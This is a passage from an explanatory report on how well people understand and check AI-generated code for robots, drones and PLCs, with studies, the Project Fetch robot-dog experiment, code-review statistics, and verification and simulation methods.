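Other experiments have found similar misunderstandings without any AI-generated code. In *A Framework for Robot Programming in Cobotic Environments* (2018), Liang, Pellier and colleagues had 11 people, most with little or no programming experience, teach a Baxter research robot to move a red block from a departure zone to an arrival zone by guiding its arm. The system then showed them the rule it had derived, which was roughly that if the red block is in the departure zone, the robot can move it to the arrival zone.

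The researchers asked participants how to improve the rule, which should have applied to blocks of any colour and required the arrival zone to be empty. At first, nobody mentioned either point. Participants then watched the robot fail with a blue block, and later try to put a block where there was already one. After each failure, everyone easily saw what was missing. Almost half had expected the robot to take the occupied zone into account, although the rule didn't require this.

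Requiring the zone to be empty is an interlock, and omitting it is the same kind of fault as the missing guard check on the conveyor. People who couldn't program understood this condition but thought of it only after seeing an accident. Learning from a real failure does little harm when a slow arm is moving small blocks. With a press or a heavy load, the failure would have to happen in a simulation, and someone would first have to think of simulating an occupied zone.

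The experiment had only 11 participants, so it can't show how common this is. *iRoPro* (2021), a later report on the same line of research, found no significant difference between people with more and less programming experience, but the groups were so small that it could have missed a fairly large one. *User Experience of the CoSTAR System for Instruction of Collaborative Robots* (2017) similarly concluded that novices' main difficulty was understanding what the robot would do and why.

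Much larger numbers come from programs for toy robots. Obermüller, Pernerstorfer and colleagues (2022), in *Common Patterns in Block-Based Robot Programs*, studied mBlock, a language in which learners build programs by fitting blocks together on screen. They wrote software to look for 26 patterns that usually indicate a mistake and ran it on 3,540 public programs. More than half (1,903) contained at least one of these patterns. In 364 programs, a command switched the motors on and nothing switched them off.

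Several of these mistakes sound right when read aloud. Consider a robot that should turn before it reaches a wall:

`if distance = 50 then turn right`

If a program tests whether the distance is exactly 50, the robot can drive straight on, because the sensor doesn't round its readings and might report 50.4 and then 49.7. The program should test whether the distance is less than 50. In other programs, pressing a key switches the motor off, but a loop elsewhere in the program immediately switches it back on. Someone who reads only the code for the key would think the robot has a working stop button.

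The researchers tested 164 examples, up to ten for each pattern, and 137 caused visible misbehaviour. Rare patterns counted as much as common ones, so this isn't the failure rate for all the programs. Some of the public programs may also have been unfinished. The researchers inferred misconceptions from the code and didn't test the people who wrote it.

A current AI model is much less likely to make these particular mistakes, but a person with the same misconceptions may ask for one, for example by typing "turn right when the distance is 50". A good assistant would correct this. If it didn't, the program would match the operator's request, and the operator would have no reason to object.

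### Whether visible steps help

Some robot programming tools show the program as a list of steps or a diagram, which people can check without reading code. In *Understanding On-the-Fly End-User Robot Programming*, Stegner, Hwang and colleagues (2024) watched 21 people use one such tool, Tabula, to program an imaginary household robot by speaking and drawing its route on a map. If a person said "put the groceries in the kitchen" and drew a route through the garage, the tool inferred that the robot first had to pick up the groceries there, and selected a kitchen cabinet to put them in.

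Participants relied heavily on the list of steps to see how the tool had interpreted their instructions, and six wanted to change or redo their program after looking at it. Eleven people welcomed the added steps as common sense and 13 objected to them, mostly because they felt they were losing control (four people did both). One participant thought users were responsible for making sure that a container was where the program assumed. That is sensible, but it depends on the user noticing the assumption. The researchers didn't count how many wrong steps people missed, and they didn't use a physical robot.

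People also have to look at the steps. *Goal-Oriented End-User Programming of Robots* (2024) reports an experiment in which 32 people told a real robot how to help tidy up after a dinner. They specified goals, such as a clean cup in the cupboard, and planning software worked out the actions. For 17 of them, the tool could also display the whole plan.

Eight of the 17 people used the display to check or correct their work, and their plans could achieve an average of 3.6 of the four goals. Four others never opened it or didn't explore it, and their plans averaged 0.75. This comparison exaggerates the display's benefit, because the researchers seem to have considered the quality of people's plans when describing how those people used it. Two more people relied on the display heavily but couldn't fix their mistakes, and their plans averaged 0.5.

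A fairer comparison is between everyone who had the display and everyone who didn't. Eight of the 17 people with it made correct or nearly correct plans, barely more than the six of 15 without it. But the display did significantly reduce the work a person would have had to do to make up for a plan's gaps. People who were more familiar with robots generally made better plans.

Diagrams have similar limits when a language model writes the program. In *Cocobo*, Ge, Dai and colleagues (2024) gave 16 people with little programming experience a tool that used GPT-4 to program a mobile robot and showed the program as a flowchart. Twelve found the flowchart intuitive, but three found it hard to follow. After the model revised a program, one of them said, "I'm not sure where it made changes." An operator in that position might approve a new version because they had checked the old one. The experiment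 measured whether people could complete their tasks and what they thought of the tool, so it doesn't show whether they could find a fault in a flowchart.

In Ge, Hu and colleagues' *GenComUI* (2025), 20 people gave a robot spoken instructions, with or without maps and animations that showed how it had interpreted them. The visuals made communication about complex tasks faster and more accurate. They also increased people's trust in the robot, which is an improvement only if people still notice when the visuals are wrong.

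### What nobody has tested

In two other recent experiments, novices programmed robots with a language model's help. In *SkillComposer*, Woods and Seifi (2026) had 12 people program a simulated robot to prepare a meal and feed a person. They recorded whether participants completed the tasks, how many prompts they used and how long they took. They didn't record whether the robot moved food or cutlery dangerously towards the person's face, or whether anyone noticed.

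In Sato, Kim and colleagues' *Robo-Blocks* (2026), 14 novices programmed a small social robot called Misty with hints from GPT-4o. Four got stuck because a hint relied on something the robot couldn't do, such as setting an hourly alarm. They found out when they couldn't build that part of the program. Novices wouldn't catch an invented gripper closing time this way, because the program would accept any number.

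Together with *RoboCritics*, *Cocobo* and *GenComUI*, these experiments had only 80 participants. Only *RoboCritics* measured whether the robot's movements were dangerous, and none of the five asked people, before a run, to judge whether a program was safe. Asking this about a mix of safe and unsafe programs could distinguish people who miss a danger from people who notice it and accept it.

There seems to be no published test of whether PLC engineers catch faults in AI-generated code. The closest is *AutoPLC* (2024), in which three automation engineers and two doctoral students rated generated programs for correctness, safety and other qualities. One reviewer pointed out that a program should return an error or a default value if a frequency was zero or negative, because otherwise it could fail while running. This shows that a specialist can notice a missing check, the kind of fault novices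 overlooked with the Baxter robot. But nobody had planted faults or listed them beforehand, so we can't tell how many the reviewers missed.

Other work on PLCs measures speed and effort. *SemaPLC* (2026) reports that an AI agent cut development time by an average of 45% across several projects. One engineer said a team wrote all the PLC programs for an urgent job in a day, ready for use at the customer's site after a holiday. That account doesn't cover how well the team understood the programs. *Spec2Control* (2025), a study at the engineering company ABB, counted how often people had to step in when a language model generated control logic. It also estimated how long it would take to review and correct the results, but that estimate doesn't show what reviewers would find.

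Kersting and Benndorf (2026), in *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion*, note that researchers have yet to measure how engineers work with conversational assistants for PLCs, including what kinds of errors the engineers have to correct and how much mental effort it takes. They built such an assistant and demonstrated it on a machine that sorts metal discs, but they haven't yet tested it with engineers. They found that the model needed more than a list of the machine's signals. Someone also had to explain where the discs were stored and which way the belt ran, things that engineers at a plant would already know.

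None of these experiments involved drones, machine tools or laboratory equipment, and the results may not carry over to them. A person who sees a robot arm going wrong can often stop it where it is, but a drone that loses power falls. A laboratory robot adding the wrong amount of a chemical may look the same as one adding the right amount, so someone watching every movement could still miss the fault.

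## How much AI-written code is run, and how much could be read

AI lets people run more code, so it could widen the gap between the code they run and the code they understand even if no one's understanding gets worse. The best-documented case with a physical machine is an experiment in which two small teams programmed robot dogs and only one team used an AI model.

### Project Fetch

In *Project Fetch* (2025), Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, describes an experiment it ran in a warehouse in August 2025 with eight of its own researchers and engineers. None of them knew much about robots, though a couple had entered Lego robotics competitions at school. Anthropic randomly assigned four people to a team that could use Claude and four to a team that had only the internet and each other. Each team had one day to make a four-legged robot fetch a beach ball.

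The teams first drove their robots with the manufacturer's controller. Next they had to connect their own computers to the robots, get data from each robot's camera and lidar (a sensor that measures distances with laser light), and write a program for driving it. Finally, they had to write a program that made the robot find and fetch the ball on its own.

The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks and the other team completed six. Neither got its robot to fetch the ball by itself. On the four programming tasks that both teams finished, the team with Claude took 181 minutes and the other team took 361. Claude helped most with connecting to the robot. The team without Claude believed some incorrect advice online, gave up on the easiest of several methods, and still had no connection at lunch. The organisers eventually gave them a hint, so the times probably understate how much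 Claude helped.

While that team was still trying to connect, the other team's robot came towards their table. The team with Claude had told it to walk forward at one metre per second for five seconds. With an invented function name, the instruction might look like this:

`dog.walk_forward(speed=1.0, seconds=5)`

The robot would travel five metres, but the table was closer than that. The event's organiser grabbed the robot and switched it off before it hit anything. Claude had written most of the program, but Anthropic describes the mistake as a human arithmetic error. The instruction was also open-loop. A closed-loop version could have stopped the robot when the lidar detected something close ahead.

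Nobody measured how well either team understood its code. People on both teams guessed that the team without Claude would do better on a quiz about the software library they had used, but Anthropic didn't give them one. Even if they were right, a team could know the library well without knowing what its own program would make a robot do.

The teams' behavior gives weak hints about how well they understood their code. Members of the team without Claude asked one another 44% more questions and expressed confusion twice as often. They may have understood less or been trying harder to understand. The people with Claude mostly worked in parallel, each with their own copy of the model. At one point their program for tracking the robot's position worked except that it flipped the coordinates. Instead of flipping them back, the team switched to a colleague's completely different program, failed to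 get it working, and then returned to fix the first one. People who knew the program well would probably have tried the small correction first.

The team with Claude wrote 10,309 lines of code and the other team 1,136. Some of the extra code was useful. For example, the Claude team's driving program showed live video from the robot, while the other team had to steer by occasional still pictures. Some of the extra code went into side projects, including a controller that let a person tell the robot in plain words to walk or do push-ups.

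### The repeat with Claude alone

Before the experiment, Anthropic had checked whether Claude Opus 4.1, its best model at the time, could do the tasks by itself, and it couldn't even connect to the robot. Ilie, Freeman and Troy tried again with Claude Opus 4.7 in *Project Fetch*, a follow-up published in June 2026. They used only the five tasks that didn't need a person at the controls, from connecting to the camera to detecting the ball.

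Opus 4.7 finished all five tasks in an average of 12 minutes and 7 seconds over three trials. The team with Claude had needed 264 minutes, and the other team never finished them all. A researcher plugged a laptop into the robot, typed the first prompt, and approved the model's commands and each switch to the next task. The code came to 1,045 lines, and much of it worked the first time.

The model still couldn't make the robot fetch the ball. It could move the robot behind the ball and knock the ball towards the starting point, but couldn't control the ball well enough to bring it back. A researcher with more robotics experience than the original volunteers successfully programmed the robot to fetch.

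### How long the code would take to read

Suppose someone reads at 300 lines an hour, which is faster than the 200 that Kemerer and Paulk recommend.

| Who produced the code | Lines | Time to produce it | Time to read it once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four people with Claude | 10,309 | One day | 34 hours |
| Four people without Claude | 1,136 | One day | 3.8 hours |
| Opus 4.7, with a researcher approving commands | 1,045 | 12 minutes | 3.5 hours |

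If the four people with Claude had divided the reading equally, each would have needed over eight and a half hours, compared with just under an hour for each person on the other team. Opus 4.7's code takes about 17 times longer to read than it took to produce. To keep up with the model, a person would have to read 86 lines a minute.

The figure of 17 depends on the assumed reading speed, and at 200 lines an hour it would be 26. It also depends on the model having written 1,045 lines per trial. Ilie and colleagues don't specify whether that number is for one trial or the total for all three. If it is the total, reading the code from one trial would take about six times as long as producing it.

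The ratio is so high because the model was fast; it left relatively little code to read. A person who wanted to check every line before starting the robot could read 1,045 lines in an afternoon, while 10,309 lines would take most of a working week. In that respect, the newer model made the problem smaller. Part of the drop in line count must have come from having no side projects and no team of four trying different methods at once, so it doesn't show that newer models generally write shorter programs. If an operator who can get a program in 12 minutes asked for ten, there would be about as much code to read as before.

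Reading time also gives every line equal weight. If one line in 20 of the Opus 4.7 program affected how the robot moves, a reader could read those 52 lines in about ten minutes. But they would have to know which lines those were, and a line far from any movement command can still matter, as the flipped coordinates show. Someone who read all 10,309 lines of the team's code would still have learned nothing about where the table was.

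These counts exclude the robot's own software and the libraries that the programs called, which the teams presumably didn't read either. People ran a lot of unread code before AI, but much of it had already worked for thousands of other users, which isn't true of code a model has just written.

### Drones flown with unread code

In the robot dog experiments, nobody reported how much of the code people read. In *Robot builds a robot's brain*, the engineer Burke (2025) used several language models to write a control station that runs on a real drone and serves a web page with a map and buttons for taking off, landing and flying to a chosen point. The code came to about 10,000 lines, none of them written by a person, and Burke openly acknowledges not reading it. When something failed, Burke pasted the error message into the model and asked for a fix. Burke explains that there was no time to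 look for bugs line by line, and that doing so would have gone against the spirit of the project.

The work took about 100 hours. Students had spent an estimated 2,000 hours over several years on a very similar system for the same laboratory. Reading the finished program at 300 lines an hour would have added 33 hours, for a total of 133, about a fifteenth of the students' time. So it was still possible to read this code, especially since much of the 100 hours was spent waiting for the models to respond.

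Keeping up with the code as it changed would have been much harder. In the project's third and fourth stages, the models wrote or rewrote about 49,000 lines. Reading them all would have taken about 163 hours, longer than the whole project. A person who reads only the final version saves most of that time but can't learn the program as it grows.

Burke calls it dangerous to fly a drone on AI-generated code that no human has checked. The flights were therefore over a large field with nobody around, with a manual remote control as a backup, and the software had a geofence, a virtual boundary that the drone must stay inside. On one flight the map failed to update the drone's position, and on another the drone didn't take off when told to. Separate, widely used firmware kept the drone level, so the unread code never controlled the motors directly. Burke could also judge the design without reading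 the details, thanks to experience building such systems that a beginner would lack.

Models can now do more of this work without an engineer. Anthropic's *Project Pilot* tested whether models could program a drone to find a particular person in an office and follow them. Its partner Andon Labs split the job into five parts and built a benchmark, Drone-Bench, that tests each one in software. The model has to turn videos of the office into a map, work out where the drone is on that map, fly between rooms, recognise the person from a photograph, and follow them. To pass a part, its code must do at least as well as code that Andon's staff wrote with coding agents. Andon didn't use a baseline from people working without agents because engineers now rarely work that way.

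The best of the first 15 models was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. In the best of its ten simulated runs, it passed every part except building the map, but its average result passed only three of the five parts. Anthropic estimates that what models can do reliably is about six months behind what they can do once, so an operator who sees one good simulated run can't count on another. In September, *Le dernier modèle d'OpenAI peut opérer un drone pour «surveiller» des individus* (Bloj, 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had become the first model to pass the benchmark.

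When Anthropic and Andon tried Fable 5's code on a real drone, errors in the map carried over into the drone's estimate of its own position and into its route, and it flew into a wall where the program had placed a doorway. A person could read and fully understand the steering code and still not foresee the crash, because the errors came from the map.

Some facts the model worked out would be just as hard to check. In one submission, Fable 5 estimated the tilt of the drone's camera from the grout lines between floor tiles and was within four degrees of the true value. A reader of the finished program might see only the angle, and would have to repeat the analysis or measure the camera to check it. At a distance of three metres, a four-degree error shifts a point by about 20 centimetres, which could matter when flying through a doorway.

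### How much AI-written code people review

A few engineers and one laboratory don't show what people usually do, but larger samples exist for ordinary software. Programmers submit changes to a shared program as pull requests, which others can review before accepting them. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by coding agents in fairly popular projects. Of these, 61% had no recorded review, 23% had reviews only from AI tools, and 16% had a recorded review by a person.

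In projects that received pull requests from both AI agents and people, a person reviewed 30% of the agents' pull requests and 31% of those by people. About a quarter of the human comments on the agents' code were instructions to an AI, such as telling it to fix something, compared with 2% for human-written code. People may have read code without leaving a comment, so the share that somebody looked at is probably higher in both groups.

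The trend in human review is also unclear. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) looked only at pull requests that projects had accepted. In mid-2025, more than half of those written by agents had no human review. By early 2026 the share had fallen to nearly the 14% they found for human-written code. But they also cite a study by Yu and colleagues in which individual reviewers became less careful with agents' code over time. Part of the disagreement is about who counts as a reviewer. For 40% of the agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had started the agent. Agents' code gets more independent review than human code if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, and less if they count as the author.

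Companies report that reviewers are struggling to keep up. Anthropic wrote in *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* that each of its engineers was producing three times as much code as a year earlier, and that reviewers skimmed many changes rather than reading them carefully. The post announced an AI review tool, so Anthropic had a reason to stress the problem. With the tool, the share of changes that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%. More faults probably get fixed as a result, but that doesn't mean people understand more of the code.

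When an operator works alone with a robot, the code gets even less review than in these projects, because there is usually no second person to check the program and no record of whether anyone read it.

### Cognitive debt

Programmers have started to call the missing understanding cognitive debt, after technical debt, an older term for the extra work that messy, hurried code creates later. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (Storey, 2026) defines cognitive debt as the gradual loss of a team's shared understanding of its software. In one of its examples, a group of students built a product quickly and got stuck in the eighth week, when simple changes kept breaking other parts of the program. They blamed messy code, but it turned out that nobody could explain how the parts were supposed to work together.

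In *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era*, Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues (2026) define cognitive debt differently, as the accumulated gap between the understanding a person or team has and the understanding their present or future work requires. Oertel and colleagues narrow this definition to one person and one task. *Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects* (2026) uses a related term, comprehension debt, for the time it will take to understand the code later.

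Whether a program has cognitive debt can depend on the definition. A team that never understood its code hasn't suffered any erosion, but may have a large debt by the definition of Tavantzis and colleagues. By that same definition, a long program that nobody has read creates no debt if nobody's work requires them to understand it. The 34 hours of reading in the table therefore don't measure cognitive debt. They are closer to an upper estimate of the time a person would later need if they had to learn everything from scratch.

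An operator needs to know fairly specific things. Before starting the robot dog, the team needed to know how far it would walk, what was in the way and how to stop it. They may not have understood their thousands of lines of code, but the near-collision happened because they didn't know one distance, which was less than five metres.

The comparison with debt also fits machines rather badly. In ordinary software, the problems usually come later, when somebody has to change or repair the program. Some programmers quoted by Tavantzis and colleagues think it is fine not to fully understand a short-lived prototype. The robot dog program was one, and on its first day it sent a robot toward a table full of people.

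Storey says programmers have long built up cognitive debt by copying code they didn't understand, but the debt can now build up faster. Many of the 76 sources that Tavantzis and colleagues reviewed make the same point, and one describes a gap between "output velocity and comprehension velocity". But most are articles by individual programmers, and the number of new ones peaked in the month after a widely read blog post by Storey, so they are not 76 independent observations. Tavantzis and colleagues treat them as accounts of what people have noticed and don't estimate how common the problem is.

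### What would have happened without AI

The gap between the code people run and the code they understand can grow even as they understand more. Someone who couldn't program a robot before AI ran no robot code of their own and understood none. Suppose they now run a 1,000-line program and understand 300 lines of it. The gap has grown from zero to 700 lines.

This objection to the idea of a widening gap is reasonable for people who can't program, but weaker for people who can. The team without Claude needed a hint, but it finished most of its tasks with about 1,100 lines that its members wrote themselves. Without AI, they worked more slowly and wrote a smaller program, which they probably understood fairly well. The objection also doesn't cover operators who would otherwise have guided the arm through its task by hand or used a specialist's tested program.

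AI can also improve people's understanding. Claude helped its team recognise wrong advice about the robot's connections. Programmers in the review by Tavantzis and colleagues use AI to explain unfamiliar code, and one describes a coding agent that quizzes people about new code and won't let them save it to the project until they can explain it. If the robot dog's team had asked Claude how far the robot would go, Claude could easily have answered five metres, and somebody might then have looked at the table. But the team would have had to think of asking. Storey also warns that generated explanations can make a team appear to understand something when it doesn't. The comprehension experiments described earlier mostly found that people who let AI write their code understood it somewhat less well.

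Some people argue that operators don't need to understand the code at all, just as managers don't need to know how their staff do every task. Storey partly agrees, since no single person has to understand a whole system as long as the team does. But when a person works alone with a coding agent, there may be no one else who understands the parts they don't.

### A wider gap and greater danger

A wider gap doesn't have to mean more accidents, because the number of accidents depends on how often people run new code and how likely each run is to go wrong. Suppose a hypothetical workshop runs ten new programs a year, each with a 2% chance of causing an accident. It should expect 0.2 accidents a year. If AI cuts the chance to 0.5% but the workshop now runs 100 new programs a year, it should expect 0.5. If it runs only 20, it should expect 0.1, half the original number, even if nobody in the workshop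 understands any of the code.

We don't have real figures for how much AI-written code is run on physical machines, or how much of it could be read. For ordinary software, *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) found that agents' pull requests in popular projects showed signs of security problems no more often than people's did, and needed no more follow-up work per line. Agents differed more from each other than from people. Those projects have maintainers and tests, and the study didn't cover robots, so the result may not apply to an operator's first program. It does show that code written by a machine with little human attention can be no worse than code written by people.

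The near miss with the robot dog happened to the team with Claude, but the other team couldn't have had such an accident at that point because its computers weren't connected to its robot. One incident can't show that people with AI make more mistakes per run. It does show that AI let beginners get a robot moving under their control several hours sooner than they would have managed alone. The instruction that nearly caused the collision was about as easy to understand as code can be, so in this case there was hardly any difference between what the team ran and what it could read.

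## Checks that do not depend on reading the code

An operator who can't read a program, or has no time to, can still have it checked. Software can look for mismatched units, run the program in a simulated workshop, or prove that it never breaks a stated rule. Separate equipment can also limit what the machine does, regardless of the program. These methods don't require anyone to understand the code, but somebody still has to know certain facts about the machine.

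### Unit and frame checkers

This line is meant to work out how far a robot is from its goal:

`distance = sqrt(dx*dx + dy)`

To calculate the distance to the goal, the line of code should square both the forward and sideways distances, but it squares only the forward one. If the goal is 3 metres ahead and 4 metres to the side, the distance is √(3² + 4²), or 5 metres, but the line gives √(3² + 4), or about 3.6. The answer is right when the goal is straight ahead or exactly one metre to the side, so a test run could easily miss the fault.

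*Lightweight Detection of Physical Unit Inconsistencies without Program Annotations* (Ore, Detweiler and Elbaum, 2017) describes a fault in a robot called Romeo, whose code added metres to square metres. The developers fixed it as soon as the researchers asked about it. The researchers' checker, Phriky, needs only the program and a table of units, which they made once for ROS in three or four days. The table covers 246 quantities, such as a robot's speed in metres per second. Phriky applies the arithmetic of units to each line of the program. Metres times metres gives square metres, which can't sensibly be added to metres, so Phriky would report the faulty line in Romeo's code.

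Phriky took 108 minutes to check 213 ROS projects with about 934,000 lines of code. A person reading 300 lines an hour would need over 3,100 hours. Phriky found unit inconsistencies in 11% of the projects, but nobody knows how many faults it missed. Of its 46 high-confidence reports, 40 were right, compared with only 64 of the 171 reports it made when some of the units were unknown.

It would miss the danger in the earlier line `if distance < 50: arm.stop()`, because 50 has no unit to compare with the distance. It also can't distinguish metres from centimetres, since both are lengths.

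*SA4U* (Taylor, Wang and colleagues, 2022) presents a checker for drone software that can detect mismatched units. The paper describes a fault in ArduPilot, a popular open-source program for flying drones. The program predicted the vertical gap between the drone and an obstacle by subtracting a distance in metres from one in centimetres. If the gap is 5 metres and closing at 2 metres a second, it will be 1 metre in two seconds. The program would subtract 4 from 500 and predict a gap of 496 centimetres, or almost 5 metres.

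SA4U works out which units a program uses by running it in a simulator and comparing its variables with physical quantities. A variable that keeps matching the drone's height in metres is probably a height in metres. SA4U found 14 previously unknown faults in ArduPilot and a similar program, PX4, most of them involving coordinate frames. But in five randomly chosen files, 12 of its 32 reports were false alarms.

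Someone who knows robots has to judge these alarms. Canelas, Tabor and colleagues, in *Is it a Bug?*, examined 180 reports from another unit checker and found that programmers often mix units on purpose. To steer a two-wheeled robot, for example, a program may subtract the turning speed from the forward speed to get the speed of one wheel. This mixes radians per second with metres per second, but it is standard practice and the robot steers correctly. In another program, a typo put an angle where a turning speed belonged, which could make a heavy robot swing round sharply. Both lines trigger a warning about units, and an operator who can't program is unlikely to know which one matters.

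PhysFrame, the program that found 154 genuine clashes between coordinate frames in public ROS projects, infers each value's frame from ROS naming rules and from files that describe how a robot is put together. Kate and colleagues classed 138 of the clashes as problems that make code harder to maintain or reuse, such as data that doesn't name its frame, and the other 16 as correctness errors. Nine of PhysFrame's 17 reports of an incorrect conversion between frames were false alarms.

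Checkers like these find inconsistencies within a program and places where it breaks a convention. If a setup file lists the camera at the front of the robot but someone has since moved it to the side, the program can be consistent and still send the arm to the wrong place. A person still has to measure where the camera is and look up which units the sensor uses.

### Simulation

A simulator runs the program on a model of the machine and its surroundings, so it can expose faults that depend on both the program and the physical setup. *Retrieval-grounded robot program generation and simulation-based correction via Model Context Protocol* showed this in August 2026. The researchers had a language model write programs for an ABB robot and ran them in RobotStudio, ABB's simulator, which includes a virtual version of the robot's controller.

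Checks on the program text alone caught some faults. Without reference material, the model invented instructions that don't exist in ABB's language, and only one of its five programs had the right content. With ABB's manual and 106 working examples from a vehicle manufacturer, it wrote 21 programs, all complete in form. A review of ten programs flagged four for problems such as a missing tool or excessive speed. But some programs that looked right still failed when they ran.

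In one task, the arm had to pick up boxes with a suction tool and put them on a pallet. The program released each box with the tool 40 millimetres above where the top of a box 100 millimetres tall would be. It used the same setting for a box 200 millimetres tall, which put the release point 60 millimetres below the top of the box. The setting should have been 140 millimetres, because the box was 100 millimetres taller. The program compiled and the arm could reach every position, but the box didn't come off the tool. A real arm would probably have pressed the box into the pallet.

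The simulation revealed this because somebody had decided that the software should check whether the box was still moving with the tool after the suction switched off.

The model also had to write programs to stack 14 boxes in a pyramid. It succeeded at the first attempt with the short boxes, after reading their size from the simulator. With the tall boxes and a different pallet, the first two programs sent the arm to places it couldn't reach. The third placed six boxes, then stopped with an error because the arm's fifth joint had gone out of range. The program had been returning the arm to a stored resting position with that joint already turned about 112 degrees. The version that worked moved the joint close to zero first, and placed all 14 boxes.

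An operator who watched the third program place six boxes correctly would have had good reason to trust it. A simulator can repeat the whole job with different boxes and nobody near the robot. But it covers only the situations somebody tries, and people can still miss problems it shows. In the RoboCritics experiment by Kim and colleagues, programs still had dangerous movements after the people who wrote them had the chance to watch them in simulation.

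The simulated workshop also has to match the real one. The researchers prepared theirs in advance, including the tools and signals, and tested everything in that one setup. If the real workshop has a new shelf that isn't in the model, the simulated arm moves freely through its space. The operator needs to compare the model with the room and know which variations matter, such as the tallest box or the slowest gripper.

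### Proving that a program keeps a rule

Formal verification can cover every sequence of inputs, including ones nobody thought to try. It requires the program and a property, a precise statement of something that must always be true. Software then searches for inputs that would make the property false. If it shows that none exist, it has proved that the program has the property.

Take the conveyor from the first section. In words, its interlock could be "the motor must not run while the guard is open". As a logical condition that must hold at the end of every scan, this becomes:

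Motor → GuardClosed

The arrow means that if the motor is on, the guard must be closed. The condition is false only if Motor is true and GuardClosed is false. Here is the program again:

`IF Start AND GuardClosed THEN Motor := TRUE; END_IF;`

`IF Stop THEN Motor := FALSE; END_IF;`

It breaks the rule, and a checker would report a sequence of inputs that proves it:

| Scan | Start | Stop | GuardClosed | Motor at the end of the scan | Does the condition hold? |
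|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | True | False | True | True | Yes |
| 2 | False | False | False | True | No |

This is the open-guard fault from the first section. A third line at the end of the program fixes it:

`IF NOT GuardClosed THEN Motor := FALSE; END_IF;`

The proof has two cases. If the guard is closed, the condition holds whether or not the motor is on. If the guard is open, the last line switches the motor off, so the condition also holds. The proof works regardless of which buttons people press or what the motor was doing before.

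An operator can judge whether "the motor must not run while the guard is open" is a sensible rule without reading the program. The difficulty is knowing whether that rule is enough. A program that consists only of `Motor := FALSE;` satisfies it, because the belt never moves. To rule this out, we can add a second property:

(Start AND GuardClosed AND NOT Stop) → Motor

A more dangerous program could satisfy both properties. Suppose it stores the fact that someone has pressed start in a variable called Running, which only the stop button resets, and then sets the motor like this:

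`Motor := Running AND GuardClosed;`

This stops the belt when the guard opens, but restarts it as soon as the guard closes, without anyone pressing start again. Someone who thought the belt was off could be caught in it. To prevent this, a person has to think of a third property, that the motor may switch on only if someone presses start.

The proof also covers only the program's variables, not the belt. If the guard switch is stuck closed, GuardClosed stays true when the guard is open. The belt may coast for a while after Motor becomes false.

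According to *ESBMC-PLC+*, the particle physics laboratory CERN has used these methods since 2019 to check safety-critical control programs with PLCverif, a tool developed there. Users can have it check, for example, that a valve never stays open for more than a set number of scans. But some checks cover only a fixed number of scans. If a valve is allowed to stay open for 100 scans, a check that covers the first 50 can't find a violation.

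### Combining language models with proofs

Researchers began to connect language models to such tools a few years ago. *LLM4PLC* (Fakih, Dharmaji and colleagues, 2024) fed the results of grammar checkers, compilers and formal verification back to a model, with a person guiding the process. According to Kersting and Benndorf, this raised the success rate on a small manufacturing testbed from 47% to 72%. *Agents4PLC* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) introduced a fully automated system. With GPT-4o, it produced verifiable programs for 68% of easy tasks and 42.3% of medium ones. These figures are out of date, because the models were much weaker than current ones.

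A newer test shows how much the checks themselves establish. In their PLCWorld benchmark, Kim and colleagues adapted both systems to use GPT-5.5 and ran the resulting programs on a simulated plant. Their version of LLM4PLC formally checked a plan that the model had written, not the final program, and it accepted the plan for only one of the 100 tasks. Their version of Agents4PLC checked properties of the code itself:

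| Result of the Agents4PLC check | Tasks | Cases completed on the simulated plant | Cases that broke a safety rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program satisfied its properties | 11 | 37 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Check ran out of time | 69 | 148 of 354 | 85 of 354 |
| Other results | 20 | 65 of 79 | 0 of 79 |

The programs that satisfied their properties did well, though probably in part because their tasks were easier. In the "other results" group, the system gave up after finding properties that were violated or trivially true. For most tasks, the check never finished. An operator who is told that a program "went through formal verification" needs to ask whether it passed and exactly what the software proved.

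### When the program and the property share a mistake

The three failures among the 11 programs that satisfied their properties seem to come from a single program. Its task was to make a gripper place the part it was holding onto a receiver. An input called X22 becomes true once the receiver has the part. GPT-5.5 instead took X22 to mean that the receiver was ready for the part. In simplified form, its program contained this rule:

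`IF X22 THEN OpenGripper := TRUE; END_IF;`

The gripper would let go of the part only after the part had arrived, which was impossible. The generated properties contained the same misreading. One of them amounted to:

OpenGripper → X22

The program satisfied this property, so the check passed. The software had no model of the plant and let every input take any value at any time, including scans in which X22 was true while the gripper was still closed. On the simulated plant, X22 could become true only after the gripper opened. The gripper stayed closed for all 1,600 scans under each of the three conditions the researchers tried.

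This program was harmless because it did nothing, but the same kind of misreading could hide a danger. Suppose the conveyor's guard switch gives a true signal when the guard is open, but the model writes both the program and the property as if true meant closed. The program could then run the belt only while the signal is true, as the property requires. The proof would succeed, and the belt would run only with the guard open. An operator who first tried the belt with the guard closed would notice that something was wrong, but if the guard happened to be open, the belt would start normally.

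Kim and colleagues describe only one such case and don't estimate how common such cases are. One remedy is to have someone who knows the machine write or check the properties. People wrote and verified the specifications in the original benchmark by Liu and colleagues. Translating the signal names into plain language also helps. Few people would object to a rule about X22, but someone who works with the gripper would probably object to "open the gripper only after the receiver has the part". A simulated plant can also catch this mistake, as it did here, if whoever built it understood the signal correctly.

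### Software limits while the machine runs

The checks so far happen before the program controls a real machine. Software can also check each command on its way to the motors. The simplest version is a clamp, which cuts any command that exceeds a limit L back to that limit:

Command sent = max(−L, min(command requested, L))

If a clamp limits speed to 0.25 metres a second and the program requests 1, the machine moves at 0.25. With this clamp, the robot dog told to walk at 1 metre a second for five seconds would have travelled 1.25 metres instead of five. It might still have reached the table, but people would have had more time to stop it.

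*Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026) used clamps in a system where an AI model repeatedly rewrote the program controlling a simulated robot arm. If the program failed during a step, the system sent a command of zero. If a new version didn't start properly, the system went back to the previous one. These measures work without anyone reading the new program.

A clamp on each command doesn't limit how far a machine moves in total. If each command can move an arm by up to one centimetre and the program sends 20 commands a second, the arm can travel a metre in five seconds. Preventing that requires a separate limit on the arm's position.

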